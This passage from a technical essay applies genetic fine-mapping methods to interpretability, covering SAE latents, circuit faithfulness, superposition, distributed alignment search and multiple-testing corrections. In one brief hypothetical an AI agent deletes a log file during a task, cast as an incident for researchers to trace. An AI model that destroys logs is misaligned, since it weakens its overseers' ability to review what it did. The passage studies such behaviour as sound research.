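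Even a correct set may explain little of the behaviour. Suppose 1,000 independent latents have background effects of typical size 0.02, and one of them has an additional effect of 0.2. The background explains about 40% of the variation in the behaviour, and the additional effect explains 4%. SuSiE-inf could correctly put that latent in a set by itself, but "this latent causes refusal" would be a misleading summary. A report should therefore give the share of variation that the sets explain and the share that the background explains.

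The estimate of τ² is only a rough guide to the second share. Cui and colleagues warn against interpreting it directly, because it also rises with uncorrected differences in ancestry. In a network, causes missing from the table or interactions between latents could also inflate it.

### How many neurons does a behaviour need?

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggested that a language model learns separate skills, and that predicting a given token may depend on one skill or several. They called the first kind of prediction "monogenic" and the second "polygenic", borrowing the terms from genetics. To look for both kinds, they compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. Predictions for some tokens improved suddenly at one model size, as if a single skill had appeared. Predictions for most tokens improved at several sizes,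 which suggests that they are polygenic.

This evidence is indirect because the study examined how predictions improve with model size, not which parts of one model produce them. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that learning may not come in separate skills, and that some of the sudden improvements could be noise, since they had only one model of each size.

Interventions give more direct evidence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, counted how many MLP neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons by a gradient-based attribution on 300 pairs of sentences. They then kept the top neurons, set the others to their average values, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. The score was the logit of the correct verb form minus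 that of the wrong one, which they converted to

faithfulness = (score with only the circuit intact − score with all ablated) / (score of the full model − score with all ablated).

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. They also calculated faithfulness with only the circuit ablated, where a value near 0 means that the rest of the neurons can't do the task. About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures. That is a small fraction of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, although attention kept working normally throughout.

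The number of components a behaviour seems to need depends heavily on the units counted. Circuits made from individual numbers in the MLPs' output vectors had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made from neurons, while circuits made from SAE latents were about the same size as the neuron circuits. The behaviour also looks less concentrated when connections are counted instead of neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons to get above 80% faithfulness. The layer matters too, because a behaviour scored by the difference between two words' logits always depends on a single direction in the normalised activations after the last layer, however many earlier latents contribute to it.

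Subject-verb agreement is a simple task. For a two-step question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the top five next words. Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. This resembles the pattern in urate, where there are a few strong, understandable causes among many weaker ones. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

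### Different circuits for the same task

A circuit's size means less when repeated searches find different circuits. In their copying experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran three searches on each set of inputs, using new examples each time. The circuits contained roughly 400 to 3,600 connections between attention heads and MLPs. On tokens of similar frequency, about 70% of the connections appeared in all three searches in the smallest model, but only 21 to 27% did in the largest, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

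The circuits nevertheless worked almost equally well. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on examples from another search, it kept 99 to 102% of its accuracy on average, depending on the model. To check that their tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, they trained small transformers on a task where a cue determines whether the correct response is to copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Direct ablations had shown that the two rules used different components, and the circuits for the two rules differed in both function and structure.

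Keeping only the connections that every circuit shares would therefore understate the mechanism. In the largest model, the connections found for all five sets of inputs recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, far less than those found for most sets. Researchers can report how often each connection appears across repeated searches. This frequency expresses uncertainty about a connection much as a PIP does about a variant, but it is not the probability that the connection has an effect. If either of two redundant connections is enough, each may appear in only half the searches.

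The number of connections needed also depends on the search method. EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, needed 1.5 to 5 times as many as the main method to recover half of the original model's performance.

### What to report when there is no short list

A cumulative effect curve shows how much of a behaviour the top 1, 10 or 100 latents account for, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a cut-off. The table gives three possible results for 1,000 latents whose effects add up.

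| Distribution of effects | Top 1 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent has the whole effect | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 latents have equal effects | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| The effect is proportional to 1/rank | 13% | 39% | 69% |

In the last case, reaching 80% takes more than 200 latents, and there is no natural place to stop. As with screening, researchers should rank the latents on some prompts and measure the curve on others. Real curves can also rise above 100% and then fall back if the top latents promote the behaviour and later ones suppress it.

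Testing latents as a group can reveal effects that are undetectable individually. If 100 independent latents have no effect, their squared z-scores add up to about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. If each has an effect of 0.02, the expected total at 1,000 prompts is 140, and a total that high would occur by chance about once in 200 times. But the group has to be well chosen. If the 100 latents are among 1,000 candidates, testing all 1,000 raises the expected total only from 1,000 to 1,040, with a standard deviation of 45. The model's weights could help to narrow the group, for example to latents that promote similar words.

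A third option is to report a direction, or a subspace spanned by several directions. If the 100 latents all push the same way, their sum, scaled to variance 1, has an effect of 0.2 and is as easy to detect as the single strong latent. A behaviour with a simple cause can therefore look polygenic in a badly chosen set of units and monogenic in a better one.

In practice, researchers have to learn the direction from data. A direction that weights each of the 100 latents by its estimated effect in 1,000 prompts would have an expected z-score of about 3.4 on 1,000 new prompts. With 1,000 candidates, this falls to about 1.2 because the irrelevant latents add so much noise. A probe is a direction of this kind, which helps explain why it can predict a behaviour that no individual latent predicts well. To show that the direction causes the behaviour, researchers still have to edit it, which carries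 the risks of patching along learned directions.

### Is "many small causes" a finding?

Failing to find a strong cause isn't enough to show that the behaviour comes from many small ones. An empty list of credible sets could mean that the effects are spread out or that there were too few prompts. The cause is distributed if the latents as a group predict the behaviour on new prompts, ablating the group removes the behaviour, and ablating any one latent barely matters. Preventing the behaviour would then require editing a direction or a large group of latents, and a monitor that tracks only the top latent would miss most of the signal.

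Such a result led geneticists to ask how so many genes influence one trait. Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease* describes a study that drew on an experiment in leukaemia cells. A researcher had disabled every gene, one at a time, and recorded how each loss changed the activity of other genes. Jonathan Pritchard, who co-led the study and helped to propose the omnigenic model, says that "we really need to focus on the network". Researchers can trace the connections between latents in a language model in a similar way, to find out whether hundreds of weak contributions feed into a few later components.

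One obvious objection is that a large enough set can explain anything. A circuit that contains every neuron has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, and the claim that everything contributes is hard to disprove. Lenient scoring makes the problem worse. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all five sets of inputs in the largest model. Accuracy was 12% when they kept only those connections, and about 97% when they kept every outgoing connection of the components involved, which they say is the usual practice. Most of that higher accuracy came from connections the search had not selected.

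Researchers therefore need to compare a large set with other sets of the same size. All 75 of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits did better than each of 100 random sets with the same number of connections. This is a fairly easy test, because random connections may not form a path from input to output. Comparing the circuits with random sets of connected components would be a harder test.

Large sets of neurons are also easier to interpret selectively, because some of the neurons are likely to fit a plausible story. Arora and colleagues chose 23 of their 257 neurons by hand because the descriptions were meaningful, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they changed the groups' strengths, five of the six altered the model's top answer in ways that fitted their supposed roles. But they reported only one strength per group from a wide range, and matched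 groups of neurons from the other 234 would have been a useful control.

The omnigenic model faces the same objection, but it does rule some things out. It implies that a variant matters only if it affects genes in tissues relevant to the trait. Boyle and colleagues checked this for schizophrenia, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, and found that variants in DNA inactive in the relevant tissues contributed little or nothing. Anyone who claims that a network's behaviour has many small causes should likewise specify which latents do not contribute, so that others can ablate them and check.

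## What if the network stores features in overlapping directions?

The latents an interpretability researcher tests as candidates depend on the SAE that produced them. A second SAE trained on the same activations will produce a somewhat different list, and the direction that helps to produce the behaviour may be on neither. In genetics, by contrast, the candidates are variants at positions in the genome, so two laboratories that sequence the same person should find the same ones.

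Genetics has a similar problem when a study fails to measure the causal variant, as in the example where B got nearly all the probability because A was missing. Geneticists can sequence the region to look for what they missed. Interpretability researchers can train a larger dictionary, but they have no equivalent of a reference genome for checking whether it is complete. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, other latents may also carry parts of that feature, and their columns in the table then don't measure what they seem to. A missing variant doesn't cause this problem, because the other columns are still correct counts of real variants.

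### How an edit to one feature affects another

Suppose feature A causes refusal and feature B is a bystander. Their directions, a and b, have length one and a cosine of 0.3. In superposition, some overlap of this kind is unavoidable. On a prompt where A has strength f and B has strength g, the activation vector is fa + gb. A later neuron that detects A by taking the dot product with a receives

a · (fa + gb) = f + 0.3g.

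This number is A's readout. The table shows how three edits to B change it, when each active feature has a strength of 1.

| Edit | A's readout, only A active | A's readout, both active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3 |
| Subtract B's contribution | 1 | 1 |
| Project out b | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Steer by one unit along b | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Projecting out b removes the vector's whole component along b, including the part that comes from A. This removes 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of A's contribution to its own readout, even on prompts where B is inactive. Subtracting only B's contribution doesn't change A's contribution, but it still lowers A's readout by 0.3 when both are active. Steering along b raises A's readout by 0.3 on every prompt. Any of these edits could change how often the model refuses, which would make B look like a cause.

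In the unedited network, the overlap may matter much less. Suppose the later neuron subtracts 0.5 from the readout and outputs zero if the result is negative. When B alone is active at its usual strength of 1, the readout is 0.3 and the neuron stays off, so B can only strengthen a refusal that A has already triggered. Steering along b with a strength of 5 raises the readout to 1.5 and switches the neuron on. A researcher could test whether the overlap explains this effect by steering with other directions that have the same cosine with a. If they cause refusals just as often, it probably does.

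A later layer can also avoid the interference by measuring A along a direction perpendicular to b. The activation's dot product with (a − 0.3b)/0.91 is exactly f, whatever the strength of B. But a network with more features than dimensions cannot do this for every feature.

### Why dictionaries of different sizes disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would find the network's true features, as researchers had once hoped. A canonical set of units would be unique and complete, and none of its units would break down into simpler ones.

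To test completeness, they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2-2B. In GPT-2, adding a latent tended to improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every existing latent was below 0.7, which meant the smaller SAE had missed some information. If the closest match was above 0.7, adding the latent tended to make the reconstruction worse because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Such latents could instead replace their closest matches in the smaller SAE.

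Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their latents are not always simpler. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first one's latents. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with six latents, for three colours and three shapes, needs two active latents to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. Because training rewards an SAE for using few active latents, a larger SAE may learn "blue square" even if the network represents colour and shape separately. They conclude that the choice of size is subjective, and suggest trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

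### What splitting, absorption and hedging do to a credible set

Feature splitting happens when one latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. This can make SuSiE's results misleading, as the coloured shapes show. Suppose the nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common, and a behaviour depends only on whether the shape is blue, with an effect of 0.2. In the six-latent dictionary, "blue" has an expected z-score of 6.3 at 1,000 inputs and a Bayes factor of 47 million, the same as A in the fine-mapping example.

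In the nine-latent dictionary, each of the three blue latents has a correlation of only 0.5 with blueness, so the expected z-score falls to 3.2 and the Bayes factor to 21. SuSiE also could not report the three latents as one credible set. They are never active together, so any two have a correlation of −0.125, and the purity filter would discard the set. At 4,000 inputs, each latent's expected z-score reaches 6.3, and SuSiE would probably report three separate causes even though the network uses only one.

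In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature does not activate on some inputs that have the feature, because a more specific latent represents it instead. For example, a latent for the prefix "ab" can include the direction for "starts with a", so the SAE needs one active latent instead of two.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, examined how SAEs of different sizes represent this prefix in one of Google's embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. For each two-letter prefix, the table shows the share of inputs that activated the general latent for "a".

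| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, three other latents had taken over most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs. The general latent was still there, but someone using it to detect words that start with "a" would have missed many of them.

Absorption can leave a credible set that looks right but is incomplete. Suppose a feature is present on 20% of prompts, and its latent doesn't fire on a quarter of those. The latent's correlation with the feature is still 0.84, so if the feature's effect is 0.2, the latent's expected z-score at 1,000 prompts is 5.3. SuSiE would probably put the latent in a set by itself, but ablating it would do nothing on the prompts where a more specific latent fires instead.

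In hedging, the opposite of splitting, a dictionary that is too small gives two correlated features a single latent. In Peng and colleagues' study, a 4,096-latent SAE had one latent for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise, which the largest SAE separated. If a dictionary merges a causal feature with a merely correlated one, the merged latent may get a PIP near 1 and form a set of one. The set would identify the latent precisely but would not show which of the two features matters. If the two features' directions are perpendicular and contribute equally to the latent, steering it by one unit moves each feature by 0.71.

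Prompts that separate A from B, such as the one about medieval swords, helped earlier because A and B each had their own column. With a merged latent, the same prompts would only show that the latent predicts the behaviour poorly, because the correlation between A and B in the SAE's training text is now a permanent part of its dictionary.

### Evidence that some latents are stable

Peng and colleagues nevertheless argue that networks do have basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

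On this account, a general latent disappears at medium SAE sizes but returns at larger ones, as in the table of prefixes. The dip also depends on how many latents can be active per input, and it went away when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many as the largest one.

Peng and colleagues also prove that if each of a network's vectors is an exact combination of a few features, and the features occur in enough different combinations, then any smaller dictionary that describes the vectors exactly must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. Their experiments covered only embedding models, and they suggest testing the activations inside language models next.

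Even in this theory, a direction is not unique if one feature occurs only alongside another. Suppose "dog" is active only when "pet" is, with strengths g and f. Then for any positive number k,

f × pet + g × dog = (f + kg) × pet + g × (dog − k × pet).

Both sides are the same vector, and the two latents are active on the same inputs in each version. Fine-mapping based on when latents are active would therefore give the same result for both dictionaries, but steering would not. Adding "dog" pushes the model towards dogs, while adding "dog − 0.5 × pet" also pushes it away from pets.

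The latents an SAE learns also depend partly on its random seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents recurred either in nearly every SAE or in almost none.

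Removing unstable latents harmed GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Individual unstable latents did not recur across SAEs, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace from one SAE to another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often divide the same region in different ways. That region is large, with an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Knowing that a cause lies in it narrows the search only a little, because even a random 450-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 59% of a direction's squared length.

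### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

A latent can point in the right direction and still be inactive when the feature is present, because an SAE's decoder sets the latent's direction while the encoder determines when it is active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such cases in a toy model with known features. The model had to fit 32 features into 8 dimensions, and in training it kept only the 22 most important.

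Bal trained two SAEs with 128 latents each. The good one allowed four active latents per input, and the degraded one allowed 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal chose the latent with the closest direction and gave the model 500 inputs that contained only that feature. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 chosen latents were never active on these inputs, so ablating them had no effect. In the good SAE, two were never active.

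Bal's abstract overstates the result by presenting the 17 as 77% of the features that passed a standard test of recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90. The 17 were the closest available matches, and Bal names only one of them that passed, with a cosine of 0.92. Across three seeds, degraded SAEs of this kind recovered only 11% of the features on average. When Bal retrained both SAEs with a more reproducible procedure, the degraded one recovered 18 of the 22 features, three of them with inactive latents. The good one recovered all 22, again with two inactive.

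Those two had nearly perfect cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998. In each case, the toy model had stored two features in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE had learned one latent for the line. A latent's strength cannot be negative, so it was active for one feature and never for the other. But subtracting the latent's direction raised the second feature's output, by 203 times the average change in the other outputs in one case and 310 times in the other. A researcher could therefore use the latent to steer the second feature, but not to monitor it.

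The cosines look so good partly because Bal followed the common convention of ignoring their sign. The actual values were −0.9997 and −0.9998. Requiring a positive cosine would have excluded both cases, along with the three in the retrained degraded SAE, so these cases are better evidence against ignoring the sign than against matching by direction.

Bal also tried the test on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with eight positive and eight negative prompts each. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, a lower threshold than in the toy model. One of those seven latents was never active on its concept, but with so few cases, the true rate of such inactive latents could be anywhere from under 1% to 58%. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

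Fine-mapping is less prone to this problem because it uses a latent's activity rather than its direction. It would be unlikely to select a latent that stays inactive whenever the feature is present. This also means it would miss an inactive latent that could steer the behaviour.

### Searching for a subspace instead

Researchers who know which concept they are looking for don't need a ready-made dictionary. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method in the dispute over subspace patching, learns a subspace for the concept directly. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that networks often spread a concept over overlapping directions instead of storing it in particular neurons.

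The method needs a simple causal model of the task. For addition, this model might have a variable for the carried digit.

1. Run the network on a base prompt, "17+25=", and a source prompt, "30+47=".
2. Replace the part of the base activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the corresponding part from the source. If P projects onto the subspace, the new activation is x_base + P(x_source − x_base).
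3. Make the same swap in the causal model. The source has no carry, so the answer changes from 42 to 32.
4. Adjust the subspace so that the network gives 32 too, and repeat with many other pairs of prompts.

The score is the share of new pairs on which the network gives the expected answer.

In the example with A and B, the supervised search might learn a direction other than a. Suppose later layers measure A along the direction perpendicular to b, which avoids interference from B. Patching along a would then also carry over 0.3 of any difference in B. Patching along the perpendicular direction, which is 17 degrees from a, would transfer exactly the difference in A. The search can find this direction because, unlike SAE training, it tests the effect on the output.

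In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with others on a standard benchmark. For SAE latents and for neurons (their term for the individual numbers in an activation vector), they trained a mask to select those that best matched the causal variable. DAS did best overall. SAE latents did no better than neurons, and often worse.

Mueller and colleagues point out that DAS was the only method to learn its directions with help from the causal model, so its lead is unsurprising. Comparing SAE latents with neurons is more informative because both were selected with the same supervision. If the SAE's directions matched the network's own variables better than individual neurons do, they should have had an advantage.

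A later competition on the same benchmark added two methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores on a hidden test set. The table gives average scores across layers for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. The first three variables concern a city, the fourth is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question, and the last is the carried digit in addition.

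| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| Neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 66 | 47 |
| SAE latents | 64 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| DAS with a non-linear network | 83 | 70 | 72 | 81 | – |

The new methods, both from one team, added non-linear steps to DAS while it learned the subspace. They raised the scores for cities by 8 to 12 points. A simpler version without the extra network did equally well on cities but scored 53 on the carried digit, no better than ordinary DAS. SAE latents stayed below neurons on all five variables. The later results therefore strengthen the case for supervised search but not for SAEs.

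A search can score higher without describing the network more accurately. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method can find a variable that the network does not have. Even a linear search can succeed through a dormant pathway. One control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights, or for a variable that the task does not need, and see how high it scores.

Supervised search is also narrower in scope than an SAE, because it can only find causes that someone has already proposed. DAS, for example, cannot look for the carried digit until someone suggests it.

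### Training for less overlap

Another option is to reduce the overlap. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves an upper bound on the side effects of editing a latent, assuming that activations are sums of features. The part of the bound that comes from the edit grows with the sum of the latent's squared cosine similarities with all other latents. One neighbour with a cosine similarity of 0.3 adds 0.09 to this sum, as much as 225 neighbours with a cosine similarity of 0.02.

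They took an SAE with 65,536 latents for the middle of Gemma 2-2B and continued its training with a penalty on squared cosines. They then fixed the latents' directions, inserted the SAE into the model so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems.

To test the result, they switched off the latent for one first name in a word problem and switched on the latent for another. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without the penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. But the names have no bearing on the arithmetic, so the test shows little about edits to features that a calculation depends on. With weaker penalties, the rest of the text changed slightly more than with no penalty.

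The penalty cannot remove all overlap, because 65,536 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions. By the Welch bound, the squared cosines between one latent and all the others must add up to at least 65,536/2,304 − 1, or about 27, on average across latents. The best possible dictionary spreads this total evenly, with a typical cosine of 0.02. Spreading the overlap would still help, since a threshold in a later neuron can block many small overlaps more easily than one large one.

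This approach also changes the model being studied. If the original Gemma stores two features at a cosine similarity of 0.3, a dictionary that forces them apart misdescribes it, which is why Miller and colleagues had to adapt the model to the dictionary. Developers could use their method to build a model that is easier to edit, but not to find out what caused a behaviour in the original model.

Gerasimov and colleagues tried to make the dictionary more reproducible without changing the network. They pooled latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those most likely to recur. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a larger dictionary with the right number of active latents may reduce overlap by itself. Among their latents for two-letter prefixes starting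 with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents.

### A credible set of directions

A credible set of latents is a short list, but directions form a continuum, so a credible set of directions would have to be a region, such as every direction within 20 degrees of a central one or every direction in a small subspace.

Researchers would first have to specify whether the direction is for steering or monitoring. In the example with A and B, adding A to the activations requires the direction a, but measuring A without interference requires a direction 17 degrees away. A region of 10 degrees around either one would exclude the other. The claim that a region contains "the direction for refusal" with 95% probability therefore has no definite meaning until researchers specify which use they mean.

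They would also need a rule for when two directions count as the same. The usual threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is loose, because two directions that just meet it are about 45 degrees apart and projecting one onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies also report how many matched pairs of latents have the same effect on the output. A credible set could use that test and treat two directions as equivalent if swapping one for the other doesn't change the results of an edit. Some conclusions may hold even when the directions do not match. In networks trained to solve physics equations, *PhysSAE* (2026) found cosines of only about 0.35 between seeds, but its measure of how localized the latents' causal effects were stayed stable.

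The data would have to include edits, because ordinary activations cannot determine the effect of moving in a direction along which they never vary. Some of those edits should be ones that ought not to change the answer. Otherwise the whole activation space would be a perfect credible set, since it always contains the cause. In the shared task, swapping Llama's whole vector at the best layer transferred the answer to a multiple-choice question 100% of the time, but transferred the answer's position, which requires changing one variable without the other, at most 68% of the time.

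Finally, the 95% would need to be a probability of being right. Gerasimov and colleagues' rate of recurrence is the closest existing number, but it measures agreement between training runs, and the same error can appear in all of them. Absorption, for instance, comes from the pressure to use few latents, which is the same for every seed.

Researchers could check this probability with simulations like the ones that tested SuSiE. They would keep a language model's real activations, invent a score that depends on a direction they choose, and count how often the 95% region contains that direction. By choosing directions that overlap increasingly with their neighbours, they could find the cosine at which the regions stop being reliable.

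## How should screening and intervention be combined?

Even a good dictionary contains thousands of latents that might matter, and far more combinations than anyone could ablate. It makes sense to screen them first with correlations or gradients and then intervene on those that remain, much as geneticists fine-map a region before editing cells. But when researchers select candidates at each step because they look strong, the scores used to select them tend to overestimate their strength.

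### A procedure and its cost

1. Before looking at any latents, write down the behaviour, the kind of prompts, the score, the edit and the smallest effect that would matter.
2. Divide the prompts at random into three sets, for screening, testing and confirmation. Keep rewordings of one template in the same set.
3. On the screening set, rank all the latents by gradient attribution and again by correlation with the score. Keep the top of both lists, say 48 latents in total.
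4. Group the latents that the data cannot separate, such as the members of one credible set.
5. On the testing set, ablate each group, then each member, then each pair within a group.
6. On the confirmation set, repeat the ablations that had an effect and compare them with matched controls.
7. Report each group with its effect, a confidence interval and how often it appears when the screening is repeated. Include the number of latents tested and the groups that failed.

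The first step matters because patching results can vary with the metric and with how researchers corrupt the prompt, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, gives an example from GPT-2 small, on the task of naming who receives an object. Ablating latents that respond to particular names reduced the model's usual 3.7-logit preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits. But with 15 of them ablated at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. A researcher who chose the metric afterwards could therefore use logit difference to report that the latents matter, or accuracy to report that they hardly matter.

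When a score is divided by another quantity, it is safer to report the undivided score as well. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, measured a circuit's error as a fraction of the difference between the full model's results on a clean and a corrupted prompt. For one prompt, the error was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. Such extreme values usually came from prompts where the difference was close to zero.

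The table gives the cost for an SAE with 16,384 latents if every step uses 1,000 prompts.

| Step | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| Ablate every latent separately | 16.4 million forward |
| Screen every latent with gradients | 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward |
| Ablate 12 groups of four | 12,000 forward |
| Ablate the 48 members | 48,000 forward |
| Ablate the 72 pairs within groups | 72,000 forward |
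| Confirm five findings, each with 20 controls | 105,000 forward |

Testing the groups and their members takes 60,000 forward passes, and the whole procedure takes about 240,000, or 1.5% of the number needed to ablate every latent. Ablating every pair of latents in the dictionary would take 134 billion passes.

When only a few components have strong effects, researchers can start from much larger groups. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, ablated a whole group of neurons at once and split it in two only if it might still contain a strong one. With k strong neurons among N candidates, the number of ablations grows in proportion to k log(N/k) + k rather than N. In checks against exhaustive ablation, the search found 97% of the strongest neurons with about 2% of the computation.

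Ablating groups of neurons and repeatedly halving the groups that have an effect works only if a strong neuron's effect remains visible when the rest of its group is ablated too. If one neuron promotes refusal and another suppresses it, ablating both may change nothing, and the search would discard them. The search can also miss redundant neurons. If either of two neurons is enough for a refusal, ablating a group that contains both stops the refusal, but once the search puts them in separate halves, ablating either half has no effect. Neurons that might be redundant should therefore stay in one group until the researcher has tested them as a pair.

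### When the statistical step is worth it

Researchers who can run the model and compute gradients will seldom need fine-mapping. Fine-mapping and gradient estimates both require a forward pass per prompt. The gradient also requires a backward pass, which typically takes about as much compute as two forward passes, but it estimates the effect of the actual edit. Guo and colleagues found that such estimates were much closer to the measured effects than probe coefficients were. For a small edit and a score based on logits, fine-mapping with SuSiE would add little.

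Fine-mapping is more useful when each run takes a long time. Suppose the behaviour being studied is an AI agent deleting a log file during a ten-minute task. The outcome depends on a long series of sampled actions, so one backward pass can't give its gradient, and 60,000 ablation runs would take 10,000 hours. If the developer has saved activations from ordinary use, fine-mapping can shorten the list of candidates before the developer does any new runs.

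Sometimes nobody can repeat an incident, for example because the developer has retired the model or the websites that the agent visited have changed. The credible sets from the saved data are then the final result, with no ablation to check them. Rare behaviours also limit the statistics. With 50 incidents in 10,000 sessions, most sessions provide little information for distinguishing one candidate from another, and SuSiE is poorly suited to a rare yes-or-no outcome.

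Redundancy is the third case. A correlational screen can list redundant latents that gradients miss, and a double ablation can then confirm them.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

Testing many latents produces false findings even if each test is sound. If 50 of 1,000 latents have an effect and a test at the 5% level detects them all, about 48 of the other 950 will also test positive. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, describes a related error called double dipping, or using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The statistician Leo Breiman called the practice "a quiet scandal" in 1992.

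Ablation doesn't remove this problem, because effects differ between prompts and an average over 100 prompts is still an estimate. Suppose each of 1,000 latents has an average effect of zero, estimated with a standard error of 0.1 logits. If the errors are independent, the largest estimate will typically be about 0.32, with a p-value of about 0.001, even though that latent's expected effect on new prompts is zero.

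Selection also makes real effects look too large. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the standard error is also 0.1, the largest of 1,000 estimates will be about 0.46, but the true effect of that latent will be only about half as large.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate among the tests. With 1,000 latents and a total error rate of 5%, a z-score must exceed 4.06 instead of the usual 1.96. If the researcher first narrows the list to 48 on separate prompts, the threshold falls to 3.28. The correction doesn't fix the exaggerated effect sizes, but measuring the effects on new prompts does.

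*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) traces the distinction between exploring data and confirming a hypothesis to the statistician John Tukey. It notes that splitting the data between the two leaves each part with less statistical power. A latent with an expected z-score of 4 on all the data has an expected z-score of 2.8 on half of it. Enkhbayar considers validating latents on further datasets resource-intensive and often infeasible. That may be true of rare incidents, but when ordinary prompts can trigger a behaviour, running another 1,000 prompts usually takes little compute.

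### Intervals that allow repeated checking

Researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the evidence seems strong enough, which also increases errors. Suppose an edit has no effect, and someone calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval from all the results so far after every 100 prompts, up to 1,000. The chance that at least one of the ten intervals excludes zero is about 19%, compared with 5% for a single interval.

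Asiaee proposes confidence sequences for such experiments. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every prompt, with a probability of at least 95% that all of the intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore check at any time and stop for any reason. In the simplest version, for scores between 0 and 1, the interval after n prompts extends on either side of the average by

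√( ln(2/δₙ) / 2n ), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

where δ is the total error rate. The values of δₙ add up to δ, so the error rate covers every check, however many there are. After 2,000 prompts, the interval extends 0.070 on either side. A similar interval calculated only once, at a number of prompts fixed in advance, would extend 0.030.

A second version gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each possible average m, imagine someone who starts with one unit of money and bets on whether the next score Y will be above or below m. Each score multiplies the money by

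1 + λ(Y − m),

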